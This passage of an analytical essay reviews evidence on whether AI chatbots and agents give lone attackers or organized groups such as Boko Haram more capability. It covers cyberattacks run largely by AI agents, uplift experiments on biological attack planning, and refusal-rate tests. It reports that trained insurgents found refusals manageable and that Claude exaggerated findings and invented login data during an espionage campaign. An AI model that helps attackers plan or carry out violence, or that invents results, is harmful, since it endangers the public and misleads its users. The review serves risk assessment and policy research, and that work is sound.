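This can make detection easier if the attacker still talks to his friends, because the authorities gain another possible source of warning. But if he talks to the chatbot instead, a brother or classmate who might have called the police never hears about the plan. The Tumbler Ridge case shows the risk of relying on the company alone, since OpenAI noticed the account but did not alert the police before the attack. Varga blames the lack of an established channel between AI companies and counter-terrorism authorities, and he wants companies to adopt referral procedures with defined thresholds.

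Any reporting threshold will involve a difficult trade-off because attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 of them. If it also flags one in a thousand of the other users, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flagged user in a thousand is a real attacker. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the false alarms, but they must still separate serious plans from fiction, anger and curiosity. Reporting every alarming conversation would catch some attackers whom a rule limited to imminent threats would miss, but it would also refer many innocent people to the police.

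Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help the authorities with this work by sorting large volumes of messages and connecting scattered information. They also warn that such systems can flag innocent people and that officials may trust the results too readily. Better sorting would still probably catch careless lone attackers first, since people who do not hide a plot from their friends may not hide it from a chatbot either.

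## AI chatbots inside organized groups

Organized groups' use of chatbots seldom comes out in court, so until 2026 researchers mostly inferred it from what the groups and their supporters posted online. Those posts suggested that jihadists used AI mainly for propaganda. For *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of the Nigerian insurgency Boko Haram. They told her that both of its factions had set up special units to consult chatbots about weapons and attacks. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026 had found little evidence that generative AI gave terrorists new capabilities. The two works differ sharply on how far terrorist groups have adopted AI, but much less on what it has allowed them to do.

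### Who Juelich interviewed

Mohammed Yusuf founded Boko Haram in Maiduguri in 2002. In 2015 it pledged allegiance to the Islamic State and became the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Internal rivalries then produced another faction, usually known as JAS, according to bicc's *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025). The conflict has killed about 43,000 people. The group is organized on the scale of a small army. ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that each field commander has around 400 fighters and that both factions have their own police service.

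Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had already studied the group for almost a decade, but she told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust building. Her doctoral thesis, *Turbulence and Stability* (Juelich 2024), was about civilian cooperation in the same insurgency. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, although one of them could describe the use of AI in 2025.

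Some of the 27 witnesses may not have known much about AI. Dominican Republic Post's *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, cites Juelich as saying that roughly ten discussed its use. That figure appears in a passage on bomb-making, so it may count only witnesses who discussed AI for that purpose. If it covers all uses, the findings on AI rest on about ten witnesses.

Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, which fits other reports that Juelich held them in the year before publication. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The former members said the group used AI in those same years, so Small Wars Journal may have mistaken the period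 of use for the interview dates. The period of use matters more for judging the findings, and most of what the interviewees described happened in 2024.

### Training, AI units and restricted access

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, came several times between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow 2026), a former commander recalls first seeing OpenAI's logo at a workshop in 2023 or 2024. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to question a chatbot. The Islamic State also gave training online and supplied paid subscriptions, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

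Former JAS members described similar training from different jihadist contacts. The two factions are rivals, so the accounts are less likely to all come from one exaggerated story.

Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. The units had five to 20 members each, according to ASIS International, and a former JAS commander described one with 23 members that worked in a solar-powered room. Members included engineers and weapons specialists. The units asked several chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, trained commanders and managed the accounts.

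Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions up to a commander or the AI unit, which sent an answer back down. Small Wars Journal explains that leaders limited access to trusted, trained people to keep oversight. This rule probably makes the chatbots less useful, because a question can lose detail on its way up and the person with the problem can't ask a follow-up. A lone attacker with a phone has neither problem, but an engineer in an AI unit is more likely to ask a useful question and notice a bad answer.

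According to HSToday, this arrangement makes the capability more durable than any single member's knowledge. The deaths of a few coaches badly disrupted the Islamic State's remote plots, but an AI unit that loses a member still has its accounts and equipment, and other people who know how to use them.

Juelich's report says that similar training has likely reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organization spreads technical skills across its provinces. This is an inference from how the Islamic State usually works, since her interviewees came only from Boko Haram. Outside the Islamic State, DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones.

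### What the factions used chatbots for

Former members said their units asked chatbots about planning, logistics, explosive devices and weapons maintenance before attacks. During attacks they asked for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards they used chatbots to review what had gone wrong. Some of the questions were plainly about violence, but others, such as those about repairing vehicles, would have been harmless from anyone else.

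Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" and thinks the debate about chemical and biological weapons has drawn attention away from its routine uses, most of which concern planning and technical knowledge. Bomb-makers also often kept a laptop beside them and consulted a chatbot when they ran into a problem, so they were getting help at a stage closer to carrying out an attack.

The factions captured military equipment that their members didn't recognize or know how to operate, so they asked chatbots about it. This use illustrates the complementarity hypothesis especially well, because the same answers would be worthless to a lone attacker who had no such equipment.

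The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives, better-coordinated attacks by smaller units and fewer losses among their own fighters. One former ISWAP commander told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." This suggests he was enthusiastic about AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI helped, because some of the answers could have been wrong.

### What an organization adds to the same chatbot

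An organization can have its members test a chatbot's answer. When a trench around a military base stopped one ISWAP attack, the group asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across and then had fighters practise. Eighteen died in training and eight succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former member said fighters could make the jump the next time they attacked.

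If those 26 were the only ones who tried, fewer than a third survived. A lone attacker who tried the same thing would probably have died before he reached his target. ISWAP lost 18 people and still had eight who had learned a new skill. The deaths also suggest that the chatbot had taught them little of that skill. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." In this case AI gave the faction an idea, but its members still had to learn by trial and error.

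Repeated attempts help attackers even when nobody dies. Suppose a third of a chatbot's suggestions for solving a problem would work, and the only way to find out which is to try them. Someone who can try once has a 33 percent chance of success. An organization that can try five different suggestions has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that works, if each suggestion's chance of working doesn't depend on the others. It can then use that one in every later attack. Most lone attackers attack only once, so they can't apply what they learned. Kaczynski had repeated chances, but he needed years to use them.

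An organization can also spread what it learns. If an AI unit teaches something to ten field commanders with 400 fighters each, it can change how 4,000 people fight. A lone attacker might publish what he has learned, but he can't train others or order them to use it.

Boko Haram's members were also better placed than most novices to judge a chatbot's answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts about untrained users apply less to the AI units, which had people with practical experience and a place to run tests, at least for conventional weapons.

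But an organization with so much experience may gain less from a chatbot than a person with none. Boko Haram already had veteran commanders, foreign advisers and the internet. Juelich told AFP that what was new was being able to get step-by-step instructions and ask specific questions (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). A veteran commander can offer both within his own field, so the chatbot probably helped most where no commander had relevant experience, as with unfamiliar captured equipment.

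Few terrorist groups can operate as freely as Boko Haram. A secret cell in a European city could hardly gather 30 leaders around a projector or practise dangerous manoeuvres without attracting the police. Aum Shinrikyo had extensive resources but controlled no territory where it could work without fear of the police. The Boko Haram case is therefore strong evidence about insurgencies but weaker evidence about small clandestine groups.

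People outside any organization can reproduce a little of what the factions built. In June 2026 Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that counters online threats, described supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing extremist groups who exchanged chatbot conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The supporters did this in channels on the messaging app Telegram, according to DW. Such a channel can let a lone attacker learn from other people's experience with the software, but it doesn't give him fighters, equipment or a place to practise. It may also expose him to researchers or the police.

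Safeguards may also affect lone attackers and organized groups differently. Former members said chatbots sometimes refused their requests, but that trained users found the refusals manageable. An organization can assign people to the problem and get outside help. In separate work on biosecurity quoted by ADF Magazine, Steph Guerra of the research organization RAND argues that cutting off information and materials may be enough to disrupt a lone individual with few resources. She considers a well-funded group harder to disrupt and suggests it might respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

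### The argument that little has changed

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, the May 2026 West Point article by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University, begins with the idea of an affordance. An affordance is something a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not its designer intended it. For example, a Swiss company made a timer to remind drivers about parking meters, and the Provisional IRA found a violent use for it. A tool can also have a false affordance, meaning it seems to allow something it does not.

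Glazzard and colleagues combine two existing lists of features that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as low cost, reliability and ease of concealment. They sort the 19 entries into capability, availability and effect. Nobody has validated either list empirically.

| Test | What it asks | Judgement of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the technology do, and what do users think it can do? | Faster and cheaper propaganda and research, with little sign of new abilities |
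| Availability | How easily can terrorists use it? | Very easily in most places, though internet access is uneven |
| Effect | What does it achieve physically and in people's minds? | Probably limited in the near term |

The article accepts that a chatbot could help a group find more and better information about a well-protected target more quickly. But terrorists could already do much of this research from a laptop, and a chatbot's mistakes might mislead them. Glazzard and colleagues found many scenarios in which AI produces a new method of attack, but little evidence of a workable way to get from a chatbot's answer to such a method. They argue that terrorists innovate mostly by finding new uses for ordinary things.

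Availability is generative AI's strongest point, since chatbots are cheap or free and easy to use. They are less available where internet access is poor. In 2025, only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique were online, and both countries face severe terrorist threats.

The article discusses the effects of AI mainly in terms of propaganda. More AI-generated propaganda might not persuade more people, because everyone else can produce more material too and audiences have limited attention. Groups that prize religious authority might also lose legitimacy if their supporters saw them relying on AI. The article adds that security worries and a lack of practical usefulness may have limited adoption. In a note, it cites an unpublished 2026 paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI and attributed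 this to a lack of operational need.

Glazzard and colleagues also worry about how governments respond to exaggerated fears. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Meanwhile, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles, and money and attention spent on imagined threats could not go toward preventing those attacks.

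### Which of its conclusions survive the fieldwork

Juelich's interviews count most against Hegghammer's observation. If the interviewees are right, two jihadist factions were using chatbots regularly by 2024, for the kind of operational problem he thought they did not have. Public evidence was lacking in May 2026 partly because people who had seen such use were hard to reach. France 24 reports that Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, thinks the interviews support what his own research had begun to find.

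The point about internet access also looks weaker for organizations. A faction needs only one room with internet access to use a chatbot's answers across its territory, even if most of its fighters are offline. National figures on internet use therefore better indicate how many lone attackers could use a chatbot than whether an insurgency could.

Religious legitimacy does not seem to have been much of an obstacle inside Boko Haram either. The former commander quoted in the title of Juelich's study presented AI as an addition to God's help. But Glazzard and colleagues raised the concern about legitimacy mainly for propaganda, which supporters can see. A commander who privately asks a chatbot about a weapon risks much less embarrassment.

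Their claim about new capabilities holds up much better. HSToday notes that Juelich neither measured how much AI improved the factions' capabilities nor claimed that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. One passage of the report, as quoted by ASIS International, seems to go further, saying that several parallel improvements enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". But this passage is about combining improvements and doesn't address whether the factions could have made them without AI.

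The word "uplift" is part of the difficulty. ASIS International describes it as an improvement in capabilities or outcomes that doesn't require significantly more resources. A faction whose attacks improved after it adopted chatbots has shown uplift by that standard, but not by the stricter standard of comparison with other available help, because experience or human advisers might have produced the same improvement.

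The interviews are much better evidence that the AI units existed than that they worked. Someone who attended a training session can reliably remember that it happened, and members of both factions gave similar accounts. He is much less able to know why the faction's bombs became more powerful, because its bomb-makers were also gaining practice and learning other things from foreign contacts. People chosen for special training may also have overestimated how much AI helped, especially when they looked back a year or more later. The idea of a false affordance is useful here because people can come to trust a tool that doesn't improve their results.

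If only some commanders could consult an AI unit, a researcher might test its effect by comparing their attacks with those of other commanders, before and after the training. But leaders chose whom to train, and probably chose their most capable people, whose attacks might have improved anyway. A fairer comparison would use commanders who all received the training, but at different times. It would need reliable records of which commander led which attack, which are hard to get from an insurgency.

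AI companies have more evidence, since their records could show what the units asked and what answers they received. Google said its experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse", according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Google has an interest in that conclusion. Even if it is correct, an answer too vague for a novice might still help an experienced bomb-maker who needed only a hint. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told Washington Examiner that interviews of this kind are imperfect alone but could be very valuable when combined with company data and intelligence. She has proposed a centre where governments and companies would share such information.

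The findings are also old by the standards of AI, because models have become far more capable since 2024. Their developers say safeguards have improved too, but in tests published in mid-2026, Tech Against Terrorism gave more than two dozen leading models thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases, and the models fully refused 57 percent of the time. A faction with the same units might get considerably better help today, but the interviews cannot show how much better.

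Efficiency alone could still add a lot of harm in a long war. If a commander has 400 fighters, loses 40 in every attack and gets no new recruits, he can mount ten attacks. If better planning halves his losses, he can mount 20, even if none is more sophisticated than before. CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A cumulative effect can be large for an organization that attacks year after year, but it can't build up for a lone attacker who dies or goes to prison after one attack.

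There is much less evidence about mass-casualty weapons. Some former members told Juelich that the group had considered such weapons, and some were open to using them, but neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate killing puts at risk. It also warns that capabilities developed in a war zone can spread beyond it. For Boko Haram, the more immediate danger may be that experienced members take their skills, including practice with chatbots, to a group with fewer local ties to protect.

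## Cyberattacks by individuals and by organized teams

Boko Haram's AI units could get advice from a chatbot, but fighters and bomb-makers still had to act on it. In a cyberattack, an AI agent (a model that can run software, check the result and try again without a person's help) can carry out much of the attack itself, because nearly everything a hacker does happens on a computer. Cyberattacks are therefore the best evidence of what happens when AI closes the gaps in both technical knowledge and execution. AI developers can also watch individuals and state-backed teams use the same model, which nobody has been able to do for terrorists. However, the attackers in these cases wanted money, secrets or publicity, and none of them set out to kill.

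### From adviser to worker

A person who uses AI as an adviser has to understand the answer, act on it, notice what went wrong and describe the problem well enough to get more help. An AI that does the work itself runs the command, receives the error message and tries something else. In the example of the home-built boat, the chatbot would cut the planks, while the builder would choose the design and check that the boat floated.

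In separate cases from 2025, an individual and an organized team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to perform tasks in their cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organizations' data and threatened to expose it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

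| | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | State-sponsored group |
| Targets | At least 17 organizations affected in a month | About 30 organizations targeted |
| AI's share of the work | Part of every stage, with no percentage given | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work |
| Human role | Set the goal and preferred methods | Built the system, chose targets, approved key steps |
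| Reported errors | None | Exaggerated findings and invented data |
| Outcome | Stolen data, with demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 | A handful of successful break-ins |

The two figures for targets count different things, so they don't show that the criminal was more successful than the state group. The criminal's 17 organizations were probable victims, whereas the state group's 30 were organizations it tried to enter. The criminal also looked for whoever was vulnerable, while the group went after large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

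The criminal used AI in place of colleagues. It helped decide which data to steal and worked out how much each victim could pay, so it supplied some of the planning as well as the technical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what had taken a team. But OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that he was talking about "a sophisticated actor", so the case is weaker evidence about novices. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

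The espionage group mainly saved labour. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed a person for perhaps four to six critical decisions. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If AI does 90 percent of ten people's work, about one person's work is left. An individual could then use AI in place of a team, and an organization with ten people could use it to attack ten times as many targets.

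However, the 80 to 90 percent estimate covers only running the attacks. People first had to build the system that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to other software, which Klein called the hardest part. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. A novice in 2025 would have struggled with both jobs.

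### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, objected that the November report described things attackers could already do with existing tools and contained no technical evidence that defenders could use. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such evidence privately with technology companies and research laboratories. This may have helped defenders, but it did not let the public check the company's claims. Anthropic published technical indicators for several cases in its next major report, in September 2026.

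Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, which could have been done with standard tools, or how often people had to step in. Klein's estimate of ten people comes closest to an answer, but it is an informed guess by an employee of Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

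Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of model odd. A Chinese state group could have used a private model at home without an American company watching, so she suspected the hackers wanted the US government to notice. If she is right, the campaign may not be typical of how such groups work. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

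Anthropic has an interest in how people read these reports, because describing its model as dangerous also implies that the model is capable. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argues that the disclosures have strengthened the company's reputation for transparency. Anthropic also corrected its summary of the espionage case a day after publication. It had reported thousands of requests per second, but the correct figure was thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

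*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, suggests that Claude's false reports may explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. The targets may also just have been well defended. In 2026, other companies and journalists independently found similar operations, which made it harder to doubt that AI agents could do much that older hacking tools couldn't.

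### What individuals achieved in 2026

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill that used AI to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker had so much custom software that Amazon's investigators would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. Yet the attacker largely failed against well-protected systems, could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and moved on to easier victims. AI made up for the attacker's lack of workers much better than for its lack of expertise.

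By October the second limit looked weaker. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker gave AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters and directed them at more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies for roughly $5,000, or $50 per success. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who watched them, was impressed by an attack in which the agents failed, changed their approach and got in after hours of trial and error. Amazon's attacker couldn't adjust in that way. The damage was less striking than the number of victims. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, and one company said its site had held only product support information.

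Another lone operator did better without automation. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a man in China who ran some attacks through an AI agent in 2026 and others by hand. None of the agent's attacks succeeded, while his own took data from three organizations and let him run commands on 11 other systems. He and the agent attacked different systems, so the comparison isn't a fair test. The agent also accidentally put his files on the open internet, which is how Unit 42 discovered him. The case shows that an AI agent's carelessness can expose an attacker, as a human accomplice's can.

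In November, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. The tools were fast but left conspicuous traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google did not say whether an individual, a gang or a state was behind the attack. This uncertainty is likely to become more common. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a large organization, but Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says they no longer reliably can. As AI makes individuals more capable, the attacks they carry out will also become harder to count.

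A larger sample suggests that skill now matters less. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score covered the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

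The scores measure how worrying each case was, not whether the attack worked. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Other researchers' cases have a similar bias. The attacker in Amazon's case, the man in China and the hacker in the Reuters story were all discovered because they left their files or tools exposed. A disciplined state team, or one that runs its own models, is less likely to appear in anyone's records, so public evidence probably understates what organized teams gain.

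### What organized teams kept

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the main difference between state-backed attackers and everyone else is now intent, not sophistication. Two of its cases make this plausible. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Both used AI at nearly every stage, and the activist had more targets.

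The attackers differed more in what they did with the results. The activist built and published a search engine for stolen personal data that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement. This could seriously harm those people, but one person could do all the work. The Russian operation stole the software for a military drone's vision system and spent days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. That information is most useful to a government at war that has its own drone industry. The Chinese group in the 2025 case seems to have passed its access to other teams, who could keep collecting intelligence after the first attackers had finished.

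Organized teams also need particular victims. The hacker in the Reuters story succeeded against roughly one site in twelve, which was enough because almost any company would do. At that rate, someone who had to get into one specific ministry would have about an 8 percent chance, and probably less, since ministries tend to be better defended than online shops. Attacking other targets would not help. A team can study the one organization it needs, approach it through suppliers or staff, and keep trying for months. AI speeds up that work too, but someone has to know why the target is worth the effort.

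Infrastructure has been a less durable advantage. Building the system that directed Claude was the hardest part of the Chinese campaign in 2025. Less than a year later, anyone could download software that did much of the same job, and the activist used some of it. The activist also paid nothing for AI, because the whole campaign ran on access stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organizations and kept research into new software flaws running while its members were away.

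The division of labour between people and AI has changed less. In the September cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more automation did not necessarily mean more harm. AI made up for much of the technical knowledge and skill that individuals lacked. Organized teams already had more of both, so AI mostly saved them time.

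### How much carries over to physical attacks

The hacker who broke into 100 companies also failed more than 1,000 times, at little expense and with no injuries on the attacking side. Boko Haram lost 18 fighters while learning to jump one trench. Anyone who builds a physical weapon has to obtain materials, uses some of them up in every trial, and risks being injured or noticed by neighbours. A computer usually returns an error message within seconds, whereas a physical process can fail without any sign of the reason. An AI agent's great strength in hacking is that it can try again quickly and at little expense, and most of that strength disappears when each attempt takes a week and requires a physical workspace.

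When an attack requires manual work, AI can advise the attacker but cannot carry, mix or assemble anything. Controlled experiments have also found practical limits to what novices can do in a laboratory with its help. The findings about cyberattacks are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many lone attackers could make a biological weapon. They show roughly what an individual could gain if AI could do nearly all of the work, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

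They apply more directly to the parts of a physical attack that happen on a computer, such as researching a target or sorting through stolen information about it. AI could do these jobs for a lone attacker instead of explaining how to do them. Money from cybercrime could also help with acquisition, although a person with $50,000 still has to find a seller and somewhere to work.

The comparison would be closest for a cyberattack that caused physical damage, because AI could then carry out most of the attack. One criminal group in the September report told an energy company that it could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the group's claim, and people demanding a ransom have reason to exaggerate. As of May 2026, according to Glazzard and colleagues, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

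## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Controlled experiments are a better guide than cyberattacks to how well people can use AI's advice in physical work, because they compare people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet. AI has greatly improved novices' answers to written questions about biology, but in the largest laboratory trial it did not increase the number who finished the work. Most of these experiments tested people working alone, and none compared individuals with teams.

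### Attack plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first such experiments, a RAND exercise in which teams of three played groups such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, while eight also had one of two language models available in summer 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9, with 9 meaning it had no flaws.

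The average score was 3.52 without AI and 3.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts thought none of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack. They scored biology and operations separately, and the overall score was the square root of the product of the two, so a plan weak in either scored low overall. One team with AI scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall. This scoring method builds in the main assumption behind the complementarity hypothesis, that an attack needs all its parts at once.

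The result is weak evidence about today's models. One of the two models tested refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it mostly went back to search engines. Walsh (2024) also objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had overstated its finding. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but the exercise had tested only the writing of plans.

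OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 people who worked individually. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes the result as at most a mild improvement over using the internet, and not statistically significant.

Amazon ran a much larger exercise to find out whether one of its own models was safe to release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken a little relevant coursework, write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In three of the four scenarios they played a lone attacker with $7,500 to spend, which is as close as any of these experiments comes to a real lone attacker's planning.

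Some participants used the model from the start and some used only the internet. Others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones were made with AI. Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only one of the four kinds of weapon met this standard, and it was not biological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test. The retest shows that the safeguards worked on these participants, but the model may still have the knowledge.

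The experts also rated the model's teaching, and for one kind of weapon they judged it expert-level in 69 percent of cases. Yet they found no material uplift for that weapon, and the model's users did not produce much better plans than people using a search engine. The standard for uplift was strict, however. A model that helped people write new plans but not improve old ones would not have met it, even though a real attacker might only need help writing a new plan.

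### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead of plans. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

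Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, and staff taught them safety but no technique. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
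| What the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What outside forecasters had expected | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The forecasters included biology experts and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also covers what they thought such results would mean for the risk of an outbreak. According to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, the outcome surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

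The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Only the gain in growing cells came close to statistical significance, and it was significant only among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

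Partial progress may matter more for a real attacker, who can keep working, than for a participant whose trial ends after eight weeks. An attacker who has got further by then might finish in another eight weeks, or might get stuck at the same late step as everyone else. The trial was too short to tell which.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of stock to order from, and nothing to hide from neighbours or the police, but 94 percent still did not finish. A lone attacker with the same skills who also had to find premises and equipment would presumably do worse. However, five participants finished without AI, which shows that a few novices can learn this much from the internet if somebody else supplies the laboratory.

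### Novices at the computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found a far larger effect on written work. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, each worked on longer technical problems either with AI or without it.

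AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Novices with AI also beat the available expert scores on three of four tests. On one of these, which tested problem-solving in virology, they averaged 27.7 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for experts and 5.1 percent for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices and doesn't show that they had become experts.

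AI made no clear difference on one task, where novices averaged 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Everyone doing this task had received the scientific paper it was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made it a test of reading rather than of finding information. If they are right, much of AI's value on the other tasks came from finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the task is weak evidence either way.

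Nearly 90 percent of the novices with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. In tests without human participants, chatbots also often answer dangerous requests. DW reported that 32 percent of requests got usable information in Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models. The article's introduction says instead that about a third of chatbots might help extremists, but the figure almost certainly describes responses, not models, and it does not measure uplift.

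### Why written and laboratory results differ

On written questions, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49 percent and novices using AI scored 25 percent. A novice who only wanted the answer could have copied the AI's, but in a laboratory a person has to do the work.

Novices are also bad at noticing wrong answers, which take longer to show up in a laboratory. In one of the Active Site tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner than those without it, but their orders were correct no more often. An expert might have caught the mistake before ordering.

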